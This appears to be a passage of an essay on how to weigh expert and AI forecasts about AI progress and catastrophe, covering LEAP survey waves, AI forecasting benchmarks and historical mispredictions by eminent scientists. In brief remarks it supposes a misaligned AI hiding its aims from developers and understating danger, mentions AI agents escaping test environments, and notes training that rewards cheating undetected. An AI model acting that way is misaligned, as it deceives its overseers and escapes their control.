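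The differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, though experts tended to expect somewhat more progress where they differed. But people in the same profession disagreed a great deal, so knowing that someone was an economist or a computer scientist gave little clue to their forecast. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

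LEAP could test citation counts directly, because its organisers have citation data for nearly all the academics and score their forecasts as questions settle. But so far Murphy and colleagues have used citations to recruit people and to check whether respondents resembled those invited, and have compared forecasts by profession. The Institute's summaries of the fourth, eighth, ninth and tenth waves compare experts, superforecasters and the public. None of them compares the forecasts or accuracy of more and less cited experts.

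### A disputed question about AI scenarios

Soon after LEAP launched in November 2025, one of its headline figures drew criticism. Panelists in the first wave read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

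Those are different quantities. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20%. So would a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone calls it rapid, and an 80% chance that nobody does. The average answer is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

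The Forecasting Research Institute revised its wording after the complaint. In the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the critic thanks the organisers for the change and links to another reader's fuller analysis of the error. The error does not affect the questions that asked directly for a probability, but a reader who knew only the experts' credentials could not have noticed it.

### The Millennium Prize question and the Riemann hypothesis

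In the second wave, in August and September 2025, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part and that the median forecast was 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a median of 20% by 2030 on what appears to be the same question.

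Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems when the panel answered. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The next day, after several independent checks, the community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The median expert had thought such an event somewhat more likely than not by 2040, and it happened about fourteen months after the survey.

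If the organisers settle the 2040 question as a yes, the median forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16. The most confident quarter will score below 0.04 and the most doubtful quarter above 0.49. This would be only weak evidence that the confident quarter are better judges of AI. If one person gave the event 81% and another gave it 30%, a yes favours the first by a ratio of only 2.7, which would move someone who trusted them equally to about 73% confidence in the first. A single question also can't show whether the confident experts understood something about AI and mathematics or simply give high numbers to most claims about AI. On the 2030 question, a yes would give the median forecast of 20% a score of 0.64.

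The Riemann hypothesis is also a question in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. An expert could have foreseen the proof without knowing whether a company's safeguards would hold against a hostile AI system.

### The 2026 waves of the panel

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. In the fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The improvement was smaller than the percentage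 suggests, but the experts had still expected it to take five years.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than experts did in the nine months before the survey's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

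Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than experts do. One is artificial general intelligence, defined in this survey wave as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming most panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists, the median expert expects that agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts expect AI to reach an 80% success rate in 2030 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, and superforecasters expect this in 2028.

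In 2022 the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than any other group. They have revised their forecasts more since 2025, as one would hope of people who habitually update on evidence, although they also had further to move. This weakens the simple lesson from the tournament that experts are better judges of AI progress, because a group that is behind in one year may be ahead a few years later.

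The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophe again, using the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates of the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe on that scale.

| Assumed AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
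|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Hinton's 10% is for the death of everyone within about ten years, while the median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives 5% to a much smaller disaster over 24 years. LeCun's "zero concerns" are as far from the panel's view in the other direction. The panel, which includes some of the most cited AI scientists, therefore falls between the two laureates. The fivefold difference between the rows suggests that much of the disagreement about risk depends on how capable AI becomes.

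Respondents in the same wave also estimated the chance of a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both see an even chance that it will come by 2035, so the question may be settled within a decade. The tenth wave, in June and July, covered benefits such as longer lives. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

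### AI systems as forecasters

Language models now make forecasts, and organisers can test them on far more questions than any person would answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps adding questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have read the answers in its training data. After adjusting for question difficulty, the Forecasting Research Institute gave GPT-4 (released in March 2023) a Brier score of 0.131 and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) a score of 0.101, where lower is better.

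The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) contrasts the statistician Nate Silver, who predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, with the economist Tyler Cowen, who predicted one or two. In 2026 the Institute announced that several models had become "statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" on its benchmark, so Cowen's prediction looks much closer.

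Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, so today's models are being compared with two-year-old forecasts made without the superforecasters' usual methods. It also argues that many of the questions are about sports results, temperatures and prices, and that few resemble the unfamiliar situations its clients ask about.

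Its most serious objection is that a model can score well by repeating prediction market prices, without adding any judgment. Some of the benchmark's questions come from these markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and its counterexample is weak. It cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts of US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to the company, superforecasters did better. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score of 0 would have been only 0.0064 better than the market's at 92%. The objection to the old human scores is sound, and the Institute has promised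 a new round with superforecasters.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimates from Metaculus's figures that in July 2026 the best AI systems scored about 31 on the site's scale, against 36 for its professional forecasters. The systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would close the gap in roughly six months. In one season of the site's main contest, people took the top two places and an AI came third. Few of that season's leaders, human or machine, were still leading partway through the next one, so the results of a single contest depend mostly on luck.

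According to Alexander, the best people and the best systems perform too similarly to tell which is better. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the uncertainty is irreducible. If the systems keep improving at their present rate, that prediction will prove wrong within a year or two.

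AI forecasting systems already have an advantage in cost. Alexander paid $8 and waited five minutes for a forecast of the chance that colds would halve in the United States by 2040. One system gave 7%, another 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5% to 10%. At that price, an organisation could collect forecasts on hundreds of narrow questions about AI incidents and check which systems can be trusted on them.

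Alexander is much less sure about distant and unusual questions. When he asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, one AI system put the probability at 1% and another at 2.2%. He supports such a treaty, and he admits that he rejected the first AI forecast that really challenged his worldview, on the grounds that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. Officials who dislike an AI system's estimate of the risk of catastrophe could raise the same objection, with some justification.

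An AI forecaster estimating the risk of extinction would have no market price to copy, but it would have read the published estimates from Hinton, the surveys and the tournament. If several systems agreed on 3%, that might only be because they had read the same sources. Unlike a human panel, a misaligned system that hid its aims from its developers would also have a reason to call the danger small, and a good record of forecasting elections and interest rates would not reveal those aims.

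## Eminent scientists' predictions about new technologies

No forecasting tournament has run for the thirty or fifty years that a new technology can take to arrive. For evidence over periods that long, people usually turn to famous scientists' past predictions, and the favourite examples are of eminent scientists calling something impossible shortly before somebody did it. These quotations are often repeated without their original qualifications, so the full statements and the reasons behind them are worth checking.

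### Newcomb on flying machines

Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his time, published an article on flying machines in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. He later reprinted most of it in his collection *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Two weeks before the article appeared, an aeroplane that Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had spent years developing fell into the Potomac River. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks after the article appeared.

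Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machine would succeed first. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he predicted that a watchmaker would build it and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't forbid large machines, because lift also depends on speed. If L is the machine's length and v its speed, then

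lift ÷ weight ∝ (L² × v²) ÷ L³ = v² ÷ L

A machine twice as long can therefore fly if it goes about 41% faster (√2 times as fast). Newcomb knew that speed adds lift, but he thought a pilot who slowed down would fall like a dead weight. Otto Lilienthal had already made some 2,000 glides in the 1890s, which was good evidence that an unpowered winged machine can come down gently. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that builders could avoid the law's limit by changing the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed and said he had meant only machines of the same model, so his law ruled out just one way of building a large aeroplane.

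He had also overlooked recent work. In 1896, before Newcomb wrote either article, Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile. It weighed about 25 pounds and was much bigger than a watch. In 1901 Newcomb wrote that carrying a man would require a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing at most a ton. The Wrights used a braced wooden frame for stiffness and covered it with cotton cloth.

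In the sentence people quote, Newcomb wrote that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact, though he thought a new force or a far stronger material might change the answer. According to the quotation collection Today in Science History, the 1903 article called it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see forces that let people fly between continents. The 1906 reprint says only that this is "not impossible". When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American wrote in *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* that Newcomb had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity". That is blunter than his own argument, but his argument was wrong too. The Wrights used known materials and a petrol engine,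 and by the time the reprint appeared they had flown 24 miles without landing, though few people had seen it.

Newcomb got other things right in the same two pieces, but collections of quotations leave them out. He ridiculed an expedition that Congress had sent to Texas to make rain with explosives, and he dismissed balloons that would float because they had a vacuum inside.

### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

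Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Reports of the speech differ. Today in Science History quotes him as speaking of "these atoms", while *Nature* applied his warning to atomic transmutations in general. The Ashburton Guardian's wire story *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, which presented his judgment as a laboratory result.

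The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that Rutherford had been discussing reactions that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton produced at his laboratory by firing protons at atoms. Each successful hit on a lithium atom released about 70 times the energy of the proton that caused it. But at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion succeeded, so the experiment returned less than a ten-millionth of the energy put in, and Rutherford's prediction still holds for that method.

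He also had a reason to speak sharply. When his laboratory split the atom in 1932, a popular newspaper announced on his authority that mankind's electrical power might increase 160-fold (New Zealand Geographic, *The importance of being Ernest*). He had been discouraging such hopes since at least 1923, when he told an interviewer that he doubted anyone could harness the atom to that extent (*The Power of the Atom*). But in private he feared that people might release the nucleus's energy before they had learned to live in peace (Science News, *Atomic Anatomy*).

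Leo Szilard, a 35-year-old Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* in London and was irritated by it. By his own account, he worked out an alternative while walking the streets. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it does protons. If an atom of some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and so on. After 80 doublings, the next step would involve 2⁸⁰ atoms, about half a kilogram of uranium.

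Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 without knowing of an element that would sustain one. He spent years testing candidates, including beryllium and indium, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there was no longer any point in keeping it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the paper that revealed uranium fission. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

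Anyone choosing a judge in 1933 by citations, prizes or closeness to the subject would have picked Rutherford over Szilard. But Szilard had a specific mechanism that avoided the weakness Rutherford had identified, and another physicist could have examined it regardless of who proposed it. In 1937, however, there was still no known material that would make the mechanism work, so a physicist examining it then could reasonably have stayed doubtful.

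### Bush on long-range missiles

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land it on a chosen city was "impossible for many years". He did not think anyone knew how to build one and wished the American public would leave the idea out of their thinking. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

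People who quote Bush as calling such missiles impossible leave out the words "for many years", and twelve years is arguably many. His advice to put them out of mind was worse than his forecast. Armies need most of a decade to develop a weapon like this, so a government that waited until it looked feasible would have started late.

Bush was thinking about accuracy. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 200 miles and often missed by several miles. At fifteen times the distance, the errors would have been too large for a 1945 bomb to be useful. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, and weapons of that type could destroy a city even if they missed by miles, so accuracy became much less of an obstacle to long-range missiles.

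### Warnings that came true and warnings that did not

Newcomb, Rutherford and Bush all underestimated a technology, so a list of such cases teaches distrust of experts who are calm. Other cases point the other way. In June 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer. Nobody had observed any loss. They reasoned that the gases were too stable to break down near the ground, would drift up until ultraviolet light split them, and would release chlorine, which reacts in a cycle:

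Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions don't use up the chlorine atom, so one atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. Over the next decade, estimates of the eventual loss moved between a few per cent and about 16% as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and Rowland and Molina shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. Their mechanism was right, but no one had predicted the Antarctic hole, which depends on reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

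Ranking scientists by citations would not have picked out Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland in 1974, when they warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Molina was a 31-year-old postdoctoral researcher, and Rowland was an established chemist but new to atmospheric science. Their fame came mostly from the warning, so counting them as eminent scientists who predicted correctly relies partly on eminence they gained afterward.

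Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines did kill millions in that decade, but new varieties of wheat and rice helped food production grow faster than the population. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would keep growing quickly, but he misjudged how farmers and governments would respond.

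In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that, within ten years at most, some nuclear weapons would go off through accident, folly or madness. None did, so he was wrong to be certain. But a safe decade is weak evidence about the size of the danger, just as it could not settle the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun. The Cuban missile crisis, two years after the speech, suggests that the risk was not small.

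### Forecasts by leading AI scientists

AI researchers have made bold public forecasts for about seventy years, and some had deadlines.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A program settled an old problem in algebra in 1996, and AI found much more important proofs in 2026 |
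| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 | Still untrue in 2026, especially for physical work |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: a generation will substantially solve the problem of AI | About 1997 | Missed by decades |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Mixed results for reading images, and no replacement of the profession |
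| Yann LeCun, 2022: a model trained on text will never learn certain simple physics | None | Text models answered his example within about a year |
| LeCun, 2025: nobody sensible will build AI around language models | 2030 | Open, though the leading systems of 2026 still do |

Simon won both the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics, and Minsky won the Turing Award. Their mistakes were more about timing than direction. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, and the theorem forecast was at least as late. A 1970 *Life* magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach attributed an even more extreme prediction to Minsky, that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

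The most famous early document is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which Minsky wrote with John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. They wrote that ten people could make a "significant advance" over a summer on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language. This was far too optimistic, but Armstrong, who studies failed forecasts, overstates it in a talk on AI prediction. He describes the organisers as basically expecting general AI, or nearly that, after a few months' work.

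Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, did better for a time. In 1965 he compared AI research to alchemy and said that early successes would give way to disappointment. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find his criticisms strikingly accurate, and note that by every reasonable measure of expertise, people should have trusted the Dartmouth group over him. But Dreyfus also held that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, which still looked prescient in 2014 but does not in 2026.

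At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He said people should stop training radiologists immediately. Ten years have passed, and he was right that the technology would become very useful. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading breast scans by 44% and found more cancers. But radiologists also choose scans, talk to doctors and patients, and take legal responsibility, and American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice, if followed, would have done more harm than his forecast, because training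 takes about five years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have cut off the supply of new radiologists from about 2021.

LeCun, by contrast, has underestimated language models. In a January 2022 podcast, he described someone pushing a table with an object on it. Everybody knows that the object moves with the table, but he believed no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By early 2023, text models got it right. He had assumed that a model learns only what some sentence states, but training on enough text evidently lets models infer much that nobody writes down.

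In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, the formula gives about a 0.005% chance of a correct answer, so long answers should nearly always be wrong. The formula is correct under its assumptions, but newer models check their work and go back to fix mistakes. If they catch 99% of their errors, the effective value of e falls to 0.001% and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 90%. LeCun's argument showed that long answers need error correction, which engineers then largely supplied.

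He has also been right about important things, including one that people who list his mistakes rarely mention. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning without human labels as the cake itself and other kinds of learning as the icing and a cherry. Most of the computing used to train the first successful language models went into predicting unlabelled text.

### What a collection of errors can show

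Collections of famous errors leave out almost all correct predictions, because a great scientist's wrong prediction makes a good story and a right one usually sounds obvious afterwards. Suppose eminent scientists make 1,000 predictions and get 200 wrong. If people remember 10% of the wrong ones and 0.5% of the right ones, a collection of the remembered predictions would have 20 errors and 4 successes, so 83% of it would be errors. If the scientists had got 500 wrong, 95% would be errors. A reader could hardly tell the two collections apart, although the second group of scientists was wrong two and a half times as often.

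Such a collection can't show that eminence makes judgment worse, either, without predictions by less eminent people on the same questions. Many obscure engineers also doubted that people would fly, and Langley, who was nearly as distinguished as Newcomb, bet his reputation that they would. The cases do show that eminence does not prevent confident errors, even close to the scientist's own subject, and how particular arguments went wrong.

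### Scoring whole sets of old forecasts

To get an error rate, researchers have to collect every prediction a person made and score them all. In 2022 the consultancy Arb did this for the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky commissioned the work because people doubted that anyone could say anything useful about the distant future of AI, and he picked these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. He reports the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

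Arb gathered about a third of their nonfiction and scored predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. It marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on).

| Writer | Correct / incorrect / ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 73% | 48% |
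| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 51% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 41% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds the overall record respectable, given how casually the writers made their predictions. That finding was convenient for Karnofsky, who had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history.

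The percentages are uncertain because scoring the predictions takes judgement. Asimov's 44% would fall to 35% if all his ambiguous predictions counted as wrong, and rise to 56% if they all counted as right. Arb's Leech writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat the exercise on one of Asimov's articles in early 2025. The model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of them the same score as Arb did. The science fiction writers gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration or Brier scores.

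Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on who scores his predictions. He has claimed that 86% of them were right. Two outside assessments that Karnofsky describes found about as many true as false among his forecasts for 2009, and nearly three false for every true one among those for 2019. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list behind the 86% claim and got 7%. In a reply, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reader objects that a forecast for 2010 that comes true in 2011 is a very different mistake from one that has never come true.

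Luu scored the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists and found that they all had poor records, including 3% accuracy for Michio Kaku, a physicist with a national radio show. He blames their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understand only superficially, which is similar to how Tetlock describes hedgehogs. The better forecasters he studied, such as Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders, knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. But Luu chose them because he remembered them as having predicted well, and he admits that this could bias the comparison.

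Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1960s book of forecasts for the year 2000 allows a rough check of forecasters' confidence. A 2002 assessment judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, while the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads the book as expressing 90% to 95% confidence. At 90%, the Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Kahn and Wiener had plenty of ideas worth considering, but readers who took their confidence literally would have made bad decisions.

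In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a database going back to 1950. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern, so a forecast of about twenty years may reflect human habits more than facts about AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people repeated this, including Armstrong and his co-authors in 2014. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this mistake to a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but the analysis treated it as recording whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and four others were in both groups. Armstrong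 and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the data by profession.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the kind of expert did matter, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the groups are small. Like the surveys, this doesn't show which group was more accurate.

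Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished problems that can be solved by steady work from problems that need a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought would probably not be solved soon. Claude proved it in November 2026, a date nobody could have predicted from the state of mathematics in 2012.

### Whether the failures share a pattern

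In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke used Newcomb and Bush as cautionary examples and wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Asimov replied that when the public eagerly supports an idea such scientists reject, the scientists are probably right. Clarke based his rule on the kind of collection that leaves out correct denials. Physicists have been right to reject every perpetual motion machine, and Newcomb was right to reject the idea of making rain with dynamite.

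In each of the denials that failed, the expert had a sound objection to the methods he knew about, and then he or his audience treated it as an objection to all methods. Newcomb went through the known designs, Rutherford was thinking of proton beams, Bush did not think anyone knew how to guide such a rocket, and LeCun could think of no text that taught his example. Denials hold up better when they rest on a law that covers every possible design, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. When an expert calls something impossible, it is therefore useful to ask which law forbids it and whether that law would still apply if someone changed the design.

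Overconfident predictions tend to go wrong in a different way. Simon, Minsky and Hinton each saw a method succeed on one part of a problem and assumed the rest would soon follow. Simon's programs proved simple theorems, but ordinary language and vision turned out to be much harder. In Hinton's case, the rest was everything radiologists do besides reading images. Ehrlich made a related mistake by extending a trend without accounting for how people would respond to it.

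People on both sides of the debate about AI catastrophe can make either mistake. Someone who says AI can't take control because no known system could do it is reasoning as Newcomb did, and so is someone who says people can't control a superhuman AI because nobody yet knows how. Neither claim rests on a physical law like the conservation of energy. Someone who expects disaster within a few years because AI agents have already escaped from test environments may be repeating Simon's mistake, since a catastrophe would require many further steps. An engineer may be making the same mistake by expecting the next generation of safeguards to hold because the last one mostly did.

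## Other ways of choosing the judges

A physicist who saw Szilard's idea in 1934 could have checked it on paper, but a minister or a newspaper editor would have had to decide whether to believe Szilard or Rutherford. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use to make such choices reasonably: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, appraisals by people who know the field (including formal credentials), each expert's interests and biases, and each expert's track record. A citation count is an informal appraisal, so someone who relies on it alone uses only one of the five.

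### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Laypeople cannot check many of an expert's claims, which Goldman calls esoteric. Whether safety training removes a system's bad aims or only hides them is esoteric for nearly everybody. But laypeople can still watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent answers none, Goldman thinks she probably knows more, though he warns that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. On AI catastrophe, both sides can answer objections, so this test rarely shows who knows more. It works better on smaller claims. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, breaks each side's case into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A layperson who learns that two scientists disagree mainly about whether AI improves gradually can ask specialists that narrower question.

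Agreement among experts counts for more when they reach it independently, as climate scientists did, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show how much more. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, her belief makes the claim 67% likely. If a colleague agrees with her but was equally likely to repeat her view whether or not it was true, the claim stays at 67%. If he checked the evidence himself and is as reliable as she is, his agreement raises it to 80%. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group who follow one another. For AI risk, it helps to ask how people came to their view, since ten researchers who got theirs from the same book add little evidence beyond its author's own view.

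Credentials show that established experts thought someone understood a field's methods and accepted facts. A Turing Award can recognize work on neural networks, but no institution certifies skill at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Credentials can therefore identify people who understand AI, but not people who judge its dangers well.

Goldman uses studies of new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias experts. Among published studies, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, but a layperson would still be right to trust the company studies less. On AI catastrophe, evidence about interests seldom favours either side, since both have a stake. A bias that a whole field shares is a harder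 case for Goldman, because asking more people in the field won't reveal it. For example, researchers may exaggerate their evidence to attract funding.

He thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today can become easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether she was right. People with proven records can then vouch for others. Estimates of the chance of extinction never become easy to check, but forecasts about whether AI agents will escape from test environments can.

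*No Trespassing!* argues for abandoning the problem Goldman posed, partly because such evidence won't reliably make a layperson's judgment better justified. The paper may be right that certainty is out of reach, but a government appointing fifteen people has to choose somehow, and weak evidence is better when it comes from several sources than from one.

### Whether machine learning researchers trespass

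Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. Medical researchers tested the claim and found that he was wrong. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes this behaviour, in which an expert in one field passes judgment in another where they lack expertise. Ballantyne argues that expertise requires both enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it.

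Trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, which takes geologists, climate scientists and experts on fossils to answer. Another is how likely AI is to cause human extinction, which depends on security, weapons and governments as well as on how AI systems learn. By Ballantyne's standard, anyone who confidently answers the whole question is trespassing, whether they are a machine learning researcher, a virologist, a diplomat or a superforecaster, because nobody has all the evidence.

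Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to add, which is plainly false here. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the matter. This can work in one direction. As a rough simplification,

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable of it) × P(people lose control or misuse it, if so) × P(catastrophe, if so)

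The first probability is an upper limit on the whole product. A researcher with good reason to put it at 2% can therefore conclude that the product is at most 2%, whatever other fields would add, but an estimate of 80% leaves anything from 0% to 80% possible. LeCun's claim that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity falls within his field, and if it also held for future systems, it would nearly settle the question. His comparison with jet aircraft depends on companies and regulators enforcing good standards, which is outside his field. Bengio is within his field when he says that training can reward systems for cheating without getting caught, but not when he judges how governments will respond.

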